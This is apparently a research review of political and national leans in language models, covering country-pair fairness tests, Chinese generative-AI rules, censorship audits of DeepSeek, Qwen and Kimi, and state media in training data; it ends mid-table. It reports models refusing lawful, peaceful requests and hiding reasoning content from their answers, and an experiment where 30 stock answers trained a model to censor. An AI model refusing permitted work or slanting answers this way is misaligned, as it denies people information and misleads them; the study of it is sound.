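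All seven models treated countries in conflict less evenly than they treated the controls. Their average scores for the conflict pairs ranged from 2.87 (GPT-OSS-120B) to 4.96 (Qwen3.5-122B), 0.5 to 2.1 points above their control scores. But much of each score is ordinary variation. In a subset of the conflict scenarios, swapping the countries produced an average score of 3.78, while changing only the first line of the prompt produced 2.54.

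The judge also recorded which country came out better. To see whether its own views affected this, Abboud and colleagues had it judge some of the answers again with the country names hidden. The last two columns of the table cover only these smaller samples and leave out answers that favoured neither country:

| First and second country | Favoured the first | Favoured the second | Neither | First country's share, names visible | First country's share, names hidden |
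|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 124 | 49 | 85 | 61% | 67% |
| India and China | 119 | 62 | 71 | 71% | 57% |
| Ethiopia and Eritrea | 115 | 50 | 101 | 79% | 74% |
| Turkey and Syria | 125 | 54 | 87 | 69% | 61% |
| Iran and Saudi Arabia | 54 | 109 | 103 | 41% | 59% |
| Iran and Israel | 22 | 171 | 66 | 13% | 36% |
| North Korea and South Korea | 23 | 192 | 50 | 16% | 35% |

The models favoured India over Pakistan in 72% of the pairs with a clear direction, and the judge does not seem to be the cause. The preference may not be political, since the models also favoured one invented country, Aurelia, over another, Ferrum, in 76% of such pairs. This is perhaps because one name sounds like gold and the other like iron. A preference for India also does not imply a preference for the BJP, since Congress takes India's side against Pakistan too.

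Some differences arise because the models have information about the real conflict. A model may reject a scenario as false if it reverses the roles in a real war, but accept the version with the real roles. Qwen3.5-122B rejected one version but not the other in 22% of the conflict pairs. Telling it to assume the stated facts were accurate lowered its score by 1.1 points. Moving the scenarios from the future to 2023, which let the model compare them with real events, raised Qwen3.5-397B's score by 1.2 points.

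Ethiopia and Eritrea had the lowest average score of the conflict pairs, 2.89, about the same as the average for the controls. The models may be unusually fair to them, or may have learned too little about the conflict to treat the two countries very differently. They are unlikely to have learned nothing about it, because the small differences in the table favoured Ethiopia more than twice as often as Eritrea.

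### Why there are so few measurements

The methods used in Europe depend on data that many other countries lack. Many have no voting advice application that records the parties' own answers, and the main collections of coded manifestos and expert ratings cover Europe far more fully than Africa or South Asia.

Some parties compete by promising jobs, roads or cash to particular groups, which political scientists call clientelism. These parties have less reason to publish positions on national policy, so researchers may find little to collect. Experts could still place such parties on a scale, but the scale might leave out what voters are choosing between.

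Parliamentary votes are one alternative. Chen and colleagues present their method as general, and other parliaments could replace the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish ones, but it needs a record of how each party voted. India's parliament passes many bills by voice vote, which leaves no such record. Where parties vote strictly along government and opposition lines, their votes may reflect coalitions more than policy.

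Helwe and colleagues found that models cannot complete a questionnaire reliably in every language. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing in English, but they then learn little about the answers a voter who writes in Sindhi or Hausa would get.

### Telling ignorance from a lean

A model may seem to favour a party because it has no information about the alternatives. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, tests whether models can state the positions that parties took on Wahl-O-Mat statements. It covers 4,788 positions from 64 parties in the last four federal elections, and deliberately does not have models take a side or play a voter. With a similar collection for India, a researcher could check whether a model can describe the smaller regional parties before interpreting its failure to choose them.

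This check matters most when the test names parties or candidates. When a questionnaire only asks for opinions, the model instead needs to understand the statements, so a test in the Pakistani languages should include reversed statements like those of Ceron and colleagues.

Ignorance could plausibly explain the Pakistani scores, the missing votes for Ahn and part of the BJP's prominence. It does not easily explain why 97% of Korean moderates voted progressive. A model that could not tell which candidate was progressive would have split the votes more evenly, and a model that simply chose the famous winner would have voted conservative in 2022. The Korean result is the best evidence here of a lean outside Europe and the United States, although the model was voting on behalf of invented people.

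Where both explanations remain possible, a researcher can run the test twice, once with only party names and once with a short description of each party's positions, equally long for every party. If the skew disappears when the descriptions are added, the model had lacked the information or had failed to use it. If the skew stays, and the model can state the positions correctly when asked, a lean becomes much more likely. Kang puts the computing cost of 5,000 simulated voters at about $0.25. The larger expense would be the list of party positions, which people who know the country's politics would have to write and check.

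## Chinese models and the positions of the Chinese state

A chatbot may overlook a new Hungarian party or a Korean centrist because it lacks information about them. Developers of Chinese models may also cause such omissions deliberately, because Chinese law makes them responsible for what their models write about politics.

### The rules and the test

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe them as an extension of China's internet censorship, in which companies remove content under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines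 national unity. Under Article 17, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before launch. Violations are handled under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law (Article 21).

A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, turned these duties into a test, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes the test. The provider submits 2,000 questions covering several kinds of risk, including violations of core socialist values. For at least 90% of them, the model must either refuse or answer within the limits the state allows. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which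 is not public but probably includes political terms.

A developer can therefore pass with a model that refuses sensitive questions or with one that repeats the official position. The 5% limit discourages blanket refusals, which may be one reason some Chinese models answer nearly everything.

The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024, and by November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps. The CAC also checks models after launch. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". It reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that companies such as 360 had improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content.

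### Where a developer can comply

Developers can filter the training data, train the model to give acceptable answers, or put a filter on the finished service. Each method should leave a different trace:

| Method | What a user would see | If another company runs the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model lacks the facts, so it leaves them out or invents something | The gap remains |
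| Post-training | The model has the facts but refuses or gives a stock answer, perhaps only in some languages | The behaviour remains unless the company retrains the model |
| A filter on the service | An error message, an empty reply or a deleted conversation | The filter disappears |

Ernie Bot, from the search company Baidu, shows the clearest sign of a filter on the service. Pan and Xu found that some questions made it suggest a change of subject and delete the conversation. The other two methods are harder to tell apart. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The developer may have removed texts about him, but models also invent biographies of people who aren't censored.

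Comparing a model's answers across languages can help show whether it refuses a question because it lacks the facts. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused to answer those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Missing facts cannot explain this difference, so the refusals must come from post-training or from a filter that reacts to Chinese text.

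### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five from the United States. They took their 145 questions from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models the questions in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and English (Ernie Bot only in Chinese). They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", and they classed an answer as "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key facts. For instance, an answer about the journalist Gao Yu had to mention her profession and her arrest.

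| Model | Year of test | Refusals in Chinese | Completely inaccurate answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT and Llama models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% | 6–10% (GPT only) |

The two groups differ much more clearly in their refusals than in their inaccuracies. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the GPT models, although BaiChuan's low inaccuracy rate of 8% may be due to its many refusals. If that rate is a share of all its replies, BaiChuan was inaccurate on about a fifth of the questions it answered. The Chinese models' answers were shorter on average, even with refusals excluded.

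The Chinese models might simply have been weaker, or their developers might have had different customers in mind. Pan and Xu tested these explanations using the 30 less sensitive questions among the 145, which covered subjects on which Baidu's censored search engine still returned information. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on these questions. A generally weak model would have refused them about as often as the rest.

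This comparison does not rule out an effect of the training data, because decades of censorship have removed sensitive subjects from Chinese websites. Pan and Xu therefore also compared refusals in Chinese and English. If Chinese texts were the only cause, most of the refusals should have disappeared in English. All the models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

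Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not prove that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least often of the four Chinese models. This is the closest the study comes to a before-and-after comparison, but it rests on a single model, which may have been more open because it came out of a university project. Three of the four models date from 2023, so the percentages don't show how current products behave. Deliberate restriction is still the most likely explanation, because weak models or gaps in training data would not be expected to produce so many refusals on sensitive questions in both languages.

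### DeepSeek-R1 from the inside

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open model, which anyone can download and run without DeepSeek's servers, so researchers could look for censorship in the model itself. R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare its reasoning with its answers.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected English questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, about 90% of them from Reddit and Twitter. They removed every question that any of three American models treated as harmful, then kept only those that DeepSeek's R1 censored, which left 10,030. R1 openly refused 2.7% of these. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer that praised China or defended its position. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China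 since ancient times.

Because of this selection, the 10,030 questions cannot show how often R1 censors. To measure that, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 subjects, and every question on 66 of those. The Great Leap Forward had the lowest rate, at 67%.

The selection also distorts the comparison of languages. R1 censored 99.6% of the 10,030 questions when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% by design, so these figures do not show that R1 is strictest in English. The difference between Chinese and Farsi is more informative, and is consistent with the developer having trained the model mainly on Chinese and English examples.

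Other models censored far fewer of the same questions. DeepSeek-V3, an assistant built on the same base model as R1, censored 13.4%. Because the two models share their pretraining, post-training is a likelier cause of such a large gap than filtered pretraining data. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 questions, compared with about 270 for R1, most of whose censored replies were stock answers rather than refusals. The official web version of QwQ was much stricter than the downloaded one, which suggests that Alibaba relied more on filtering the web service.

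Very little post-training may be enough to make a model censor a subject. Naseh and colleagues added 30 stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. It also began to censor other sensitive subjects, so a developer may end up with more censorship than it intended.

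*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) finds a pattern of internal activity tied to Chinese government positions in both Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. This is further evidence that the behaviour is in the models themselves.

### What disappears between the reasoning and the answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's own service to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 subjects of censored articles. The service returned an error or an empty reply for 12 of them (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained at least one of the subject's keywords but the answer contained none. Most of these subjects involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

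The measure of omission is rough because an answer can discuss a subject without repeating its keywords. Qiu and colleagues found no such omissions among 20 harmless subjects, but a sample that small would contain none about 10% of the time even if the true rate were also 11%.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for smaller omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers often lacked words that appeared in these replies, such as "objective", "suggestion", "improve" and "transparency", which the researchers interpret as the suppression of critical analysis. A simpler explanation for most of these words is that V3, given notes without a question, may well have reviewed the notes, and "objective", "suggestion" and "improve" are typical words in a review. R1's answers also used words such as "innovation" and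 "enhance" more often than V3's replies did. The researchers connect these words with propaganda because they are common in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, but they are common in most formal Chinese writing.

The count of 72 is therefore better evidence than the word lists. A count of refusals misses most of the censorship in R1, because these omissions were six times as common as errors and empty replies. Naseh and colleagues found a higher rate of censorship in R1 itself, but they used questions selected because R1 censored them, and their rate included stock answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rate was higher because Naseh and colleagues used smaller models trained on R1's output, which might be more restricted, but those models censored at most 0.3% of the questions.

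### The same model on another company's servers

Companies outside China also run R1 for their customers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek's own version with the one on Amazon Web Services (AWS), using 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. They did not decide which answers were correct. Instead, they measured how far each model's answers were from those of other, mostly Western models. In one of their two methods, another language model rated each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored, and the deviation on a question was

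*d* = (rating of the tested model) − (median rating of the other models)

A model's overall score was the median of *d* over all the questions.

DeepSeek's own version deviated significantly from the other models, but the AWS version did not. Neither deviated on 100 questions about sensitive American subjects. The pattern also appears outside China. Meta's chatbot deviated on questions about Meta, while the open version of Llama 4, the model behind it, did not.

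If R1's censorship is in the model, as Naseh and colleagues found, it should also have appeared on AWS. Sampling is unlikely to explain the conflict, because R1 censored over 90% of questions on most subjects in the earlier test. The difference more likely comes from how each company or team ran the model, including any hidden instructions it added, but neither study tested this. Until someone does, anyone making a claim about R1 should specify who was running it.

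Retraining by another company does not reliably remove the state's positions either. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance of public opinion. This seems to conflict with the 0.3% rate in the models trained on R1's output, four of which were built on Qwen. But Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock answers like R1's, so they would not have counted a subtler slant in an otherwise normal answer.

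### Newer models and the language of the question

Newer Chinese models often answer sensitive questions but give the state's view. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, human reviewers found the party's framing in 94% of Qwen's Chinese answers to the 32 questions and 78% of DeepSeek's. They also found factual errors in 34% of DeepSeek's answers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images, from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3.5.

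The American government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, roughly the same as a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Kimi matched only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

An earlier CAISI evaluation compared DeepSeek with four American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did. This ratio means little without the underlying rates, since it could be 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. CAISI is also not neutral. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government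 report* notes that the report described the Chinese models as "adversary AI", and that President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations. The difference between languages is more credible, because researchers outside the American government also found it.

CEIAS tested whether the state's positions also appear in answers about other countries. In April 2026 it asked DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. The subjects ranged from food to human rights. Anthropic's Claude rated each answer from 0 to 3, where a 2 or 3 meant that material about China had displaced much or nearly all of the material about the country. For instance, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then praised China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist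 Party.

On the ten most affected subjects, the share of such answers was:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Whether an answer switched to China depended much more on the subject than on the country in the question. Answers about food, geography, education and most economic questions stayed on that country. When asked in English how a country treats its political opposition, Kimi switched to China in 69% of its answers. Whether the country was friendly to China made little difference. This looks like the result Naseh and colleagues got when they trained a model on 30 examples about one sensitive subject and it also censored others. Keyword filters could have the same effect.

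CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions on to various hosting companies, so its rates may not apply to the developers' own services. It also asked each question only once per language and relied on machine translation and a single AI judge. These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they do not easily explain why three of the four models changed so much between languages and the fourth did not.

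The audits put DeepSeek's rate of censorship in Chinese anywhere between 2% and nearly 100%:

| Audit | DeepSeek model | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | R1 | 646 censored subjects | Error or empty reply | 1.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | R1 | 646 censored subjects | No keyword in the answer | 11.1% |
| NIST | R1, May 2025 version | Politically sensitive questions | Match with party talking points | about 26% |
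| Pan and Xu | 2025 model | 145 political questions | Refusal | 36% |
| CEIAS | V3.2 | Ten subjects in 36 countries | China displaces the country | 75% |
| *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* | Not the same in every test | 32 questions | Official framing | 78% |
| Naseh and colleagues | R1 | 10,030 questions R1 had censored in English | Refusal or stock answer | 99.6% |

Each of these figures counts something different, so they do not contradict each other. They also do not form a trend from older to newer models. A single figure can make DeepSeek look almost open or almost completely censored if it is quoted without the type of question and the counting rule.

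### Taiwan

Even models that are otherwise less affected often follow the official line on Taiwan. In the CEIAS test, Qwen gave a state-aligned answer to 97.5% of the questions about Taiwan, DeepSeek to 90%, Kimi to 87.5% and GLM to 50%. Qwen began its answer about Taiwan's national cuisine by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models in February 2026 with ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament. An answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and contained none of a list of phrases associated with Beijing. A reply that only described the island's status as disputed would fail, so a low score does not always mean that the model's answers supported Beijing.

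| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2 (China) | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat (China) | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max (China) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 are striking even with ten questions, although some of Qwen's failures were error messages from the service. Most of the smaller differences are too uncertain to interpret. Mistral did worse than MiniMax, a Chinese model, and Grok got the same scores as MiniMax. Ko writes that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between languages, but in the paper's results five models, including the two with only zeros, had the same result on every question in both languages.

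Ko also argues that the Chinese models' lower scores in English point to deliberate propaganda for foreign readers. The argument rests mainly on DeepSeek Chat, which passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English and none the other way round. Ko's test gives *p* = 0.046, but it uses an approximation that is unreliable when only four answers differ. The exact probability of all four differing in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is not significant. Kimi's scores in the two languages differed by one question, and MiniMax did better in English.

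A small set of questions can produce such patterns by chance. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compared how often models refused questions on subjects sensitive to the party and on other subjects. With eight questions, Kimi-K2's refusal rate was 88 percentage points higher on the sensitive subjects, but with 32 questions the gap fell to 9 points. For an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 75 points to −3. The larger tests by CAISI and CEIAS also found more state-aligned answers in Chinese than in English. Ko used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, which may have led some models to assume a Taiwanese reader, but did not test simplified characters for comparison.

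### State-aligned answers are not left or right

A model can give state-aligned answers about China and also have an ordinary economic and cultural lean. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen does not place a model on the left or the right of German or Swiss politics. Repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan doesn't either, because agreeing with a communist government about sovereignty does not imply a preference for higher taxes or a larger welfare state.

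Evidence from other countries also suggests that the Chinese state's rules have not shifted the models' views in general. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably on the Swiss questionnaire, and DeepSeek-V3 agreed most with the German centre-left. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports a finding by Haslett and colleagues that even Chinese models' answers to moral questions in Mandarin were closer to the values of Western populations than to those of the Chinese population.

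The CEIAS results limit what this resemblance shows. A voting advice questionnaire offers only a few fixed answers, so a model cannot add a paragraph about China. Kimi might therefore look like a Western model in such a test and still fail to explain to a voter how a government treats the opposition. The Swiss result is weak evidence of how Kimi would answer an open question about a country's politics.

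Responses to requests for help organising people show most clearly that state alignment differs from a political lean. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared these requests with requests to express a political view. The Chinese models refused to help with mobilisation much more often, even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and pro-government. A model that only favoured the government would have helped its supporters. Earlier research by Pan and others found the same priority among China's human censors, who often tolerated criticism but suppressed collective action. The models were stricter than the censors, because they also refused 42% of the anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise anyone. In a separate test, three of the models correctly classified 95% of such criticism as unlikely to mobilise anyone, so they do not seem to refuse it because they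 mistake it for a call to protest.

Combining a model's political lean and its refusals in one score would hide both. Suppose a model answers 80 questions about economic and social policy with an average lean of −0.3, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and refuses 20 questions about China. If the researcher counts refusals as 0, the overall score is (80 × −0.3 + 20 × 0)/100 = −0.24. The model appears slightly more moderate because it refused a fifth of the questions. Reporting the lean of −0.3 and the refusal rate of 20% separately avoids this.

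A model's political lean and its agreement with the Chinese state are hardest to separate in Taiwan, where the parties' main dispute is over relations with China. The Democratic Progressive Party stresses Taiwan's separate identity, while the Kuomintang wants closer ties with Beijing. Neither accepts rule by the People's Republic, so a model that repeats Beijing's position is far from both, but it may still influence a voter's choice between them. Ko's questions cannot measure this, because a typical politician from either party would pass most of them.

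## Training data or post-training: where a national lean comes from

Post-training is probably one reason DeepSeek and Qwen repeat the Chinese state's positions, since Chinese developers have a legal duty to keep their models close to those positions. It is unlikely to be the only reason, because American models, whose developers have no such duty, also describe the Chinese government more favourably when asked in Chinese.

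The other possible source is the pretraining text, which a government can influence by controlling the press. Faulborn and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants, and their results suggested that the ordinary left-right lean comes from post-training, but the base models' answers were too erratic for a firm conclusion. Two papers from May 2026 examined the source of national leans and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

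### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*) that a national lean comes from training text. They ran six studies, five of them on China. They acknowledge that no single study proves the claim, but each tests a step in the argument that the others do not.

They first searched for state-written text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. They compared the pages with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants checked samples of the matches and judged at least 86% to be copying, even among the weakest matches.

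About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages matched, or 1.64%. The rate was 3% to 24% for pages that named political leaders or institutions, and close to the overall rate for pages about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the state's wording, which other sites had copied.

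Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary for general readers, says that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such data than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares pages anywhere on the web that contain copied state text with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large and is the fairer figure to quote.

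OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised state text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of phrases typical of state media and counted how often each model continued with a near copy of the next ten. In January 2025 the models did this for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were not easier to guess, since only 6% of them had a single known continuation in the web data, compared with 44% of the other phrases.

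The team later repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Some of the increase may come from the method, because the newer models could write replies up to four times as long and the scoring looked for the best match anywhere in the reply, which gave longer replies more chances to match.

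### Adding state media to a model

A model can memorise a phrase without adopting its point of view, so Waight and colleagues also tested what state text does to a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining in three separate versions:

- on scripted newspaper articles;
- on other articles from the state-controlled press, matched by topic, year and length;
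- on random Chinese web pages without state text.

Each version then got the same short, mostly English post-training so that it could answer questions. For each of 144 Chinese prompts about China, GPT-4o compared the version's answer with that of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and picked the one more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, each version's answers would be picked half of the time.

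After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 web pages still answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

The difference between scripted and unscripted articles is the most informative result. Both kinds came from the state-controlled Chinese press and covered similar subjects, so the difference shows that the scripts have an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. The 80% figure is weak evidence about commercial models, because language models are influenced most by the text they are trained on last, and this model was trained only on scripted articles at the end of its pretraining. In CulturaX, matching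 pages make up 1.64% of the Chinese text. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B also made the answers more favourable.

### The same government in two languages

If state media influence a model mainly through the language they appear in, a commercial model should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages, such as whether a leader is a dictator or an institution is corrupt. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they chose the answer to the Chinese question 52.8% of the time, so the model was not simply more positive about everything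 in Chinese.

The team then put 828 questions about six countries to four models in March and May 2024 and used language models to judge the answers. On questions about China, asking in Chinese produced the more favourable answer in 68.8% of pairs for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. These shares measure how consistently the answers differ but not by how much, so a model whose Chinese answers were only slightly warmer every time would score 100%.

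The researchers wrote those questions themselves, and few people ask a chatbot questions such as whether the National People's Congress is a rubber stamp. The fifth study therefore used 822 real requests to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese. However, the paper reports that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the ChatGPT data concerned Chinese politics, and nearly half of those sampled asked the model to write something, such as a school essay.

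### Thirty-seven countries

China could be a special case, so the sixth study covered 37 other countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, so its media probably supply much of the political text in that language that models are trained on. This criterion excludes Spanish and Arabic. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to the same four models in January and February 2025, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom scores.

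For countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. The pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself.

This result is a correlation, and Turkmenistan and Norway differ in more than their press. Models are worse at Turkmen than Norwegian, and in a language they handle poorly they may give vaguer, blander answers, which a judge could mistake for approval. But Estonian is also a small language, and answers showed no such favour in the group of countries with the freest press, which includes Estonia. Models may also adapt to who the user seems to be, as they did in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment with self-declared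 conservatives. If they simply flattered the user's country, though, they should have done so in Norwegian and Danish too. A model might still have learned that people writing in Turkmen expect praise of the government, but it would have learned this from Turkmen texts, which is close to what Waight and colleagues claim.

### Newer models, and DeepSeek's English answers

All the commercial models in the *Nature* paper are now obsolete, so the researchers repeated the main tests in 2026. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Good Authority shows that the link with press freedom also holds for GPT-5.5.

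In the original tests, the judge compared a refusal like any other answer, but in the repetitions the researchers removed any question that the model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in one or both languages, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries, while GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5%. The scores for the models that refuse most therefore leave out many questions, perhaps the most sensitive ones.

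DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one in only 59% of pairs, so by this measure it looks less affected than GPT-4o. This is because its English answers also praise China, calling the political system a "whole-process people's democracy", the official term. The measure compares answers between languages, so it cannot detect a lean that is equally strong in both.

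The researchers therefore also compared different models in the same language and ranked them on a Bradley–Terry scale, the method Di Leo and colleagues used to rank parties. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model, so it would win about 40 of 41 comparisons with an average competitor. *Cross-Model Audit* names two judges for this test, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, the second of which comes from the same company as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

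DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers are far more favourable to China than GPT-5.5's, though both models were probably trained on much of the same English web text. State media on the open web are therefore unlikely to explain the difference by themselves. DeepSeek either chose different pretraining text or changed the model after pretraining.

### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with the assistants built from them. Four are Chinese: Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 from 01.AI and GLM 4 from Zhipu. Llama 3 and Gemma 4 are American, and Mistral 7B is French.

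Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short stories, each about a conflict between two countries, and filled in the names from a set of eight countries, which makes 28 pairs. Each model read a story and had to choose which of the two countries acted more justifiably. In one story, a military plane from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A says the plane entered because of a navigation error, and B says it entered deliberately.

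Because base models can't hold a conversation, Bladon and Bent recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word instead of waiting for a reply. The score for China in a pair is the log-odds,

score = ln(*P*(China) / *P*(other country))

averaged over both orders of the two names. Suppose the model gives China 80% when China is option A and 60% when it is option B. The score is then (ln(80/20) + ln(60/40))/2 = (1.39 + 0.41)/2 = 0.90. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. A model that always prefers option A scores zero, because its habit helps China in one order and hurts it equally in the other.

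Bladon and Bent also asked which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should now choose the other country. If it chooses China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. They kept the 31 stories in which the chosen country switched between the two questions in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. Selecting stories that show clear preferences may exaggerate the size of those preferences, but a looser rule that kept 75 stories gave results in the same direction.

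The table shows the scores for China in English, and how far they moved when the whole prompt was in Chinese. The base scores for the three Western models follow from the changes that Bladon and Bent report:

| Model | Base, English | Post-trained, English | Shift in Chinese, base | Shift in Chinese, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.32 | −0.47 |
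| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +0.81 | +0.25 |
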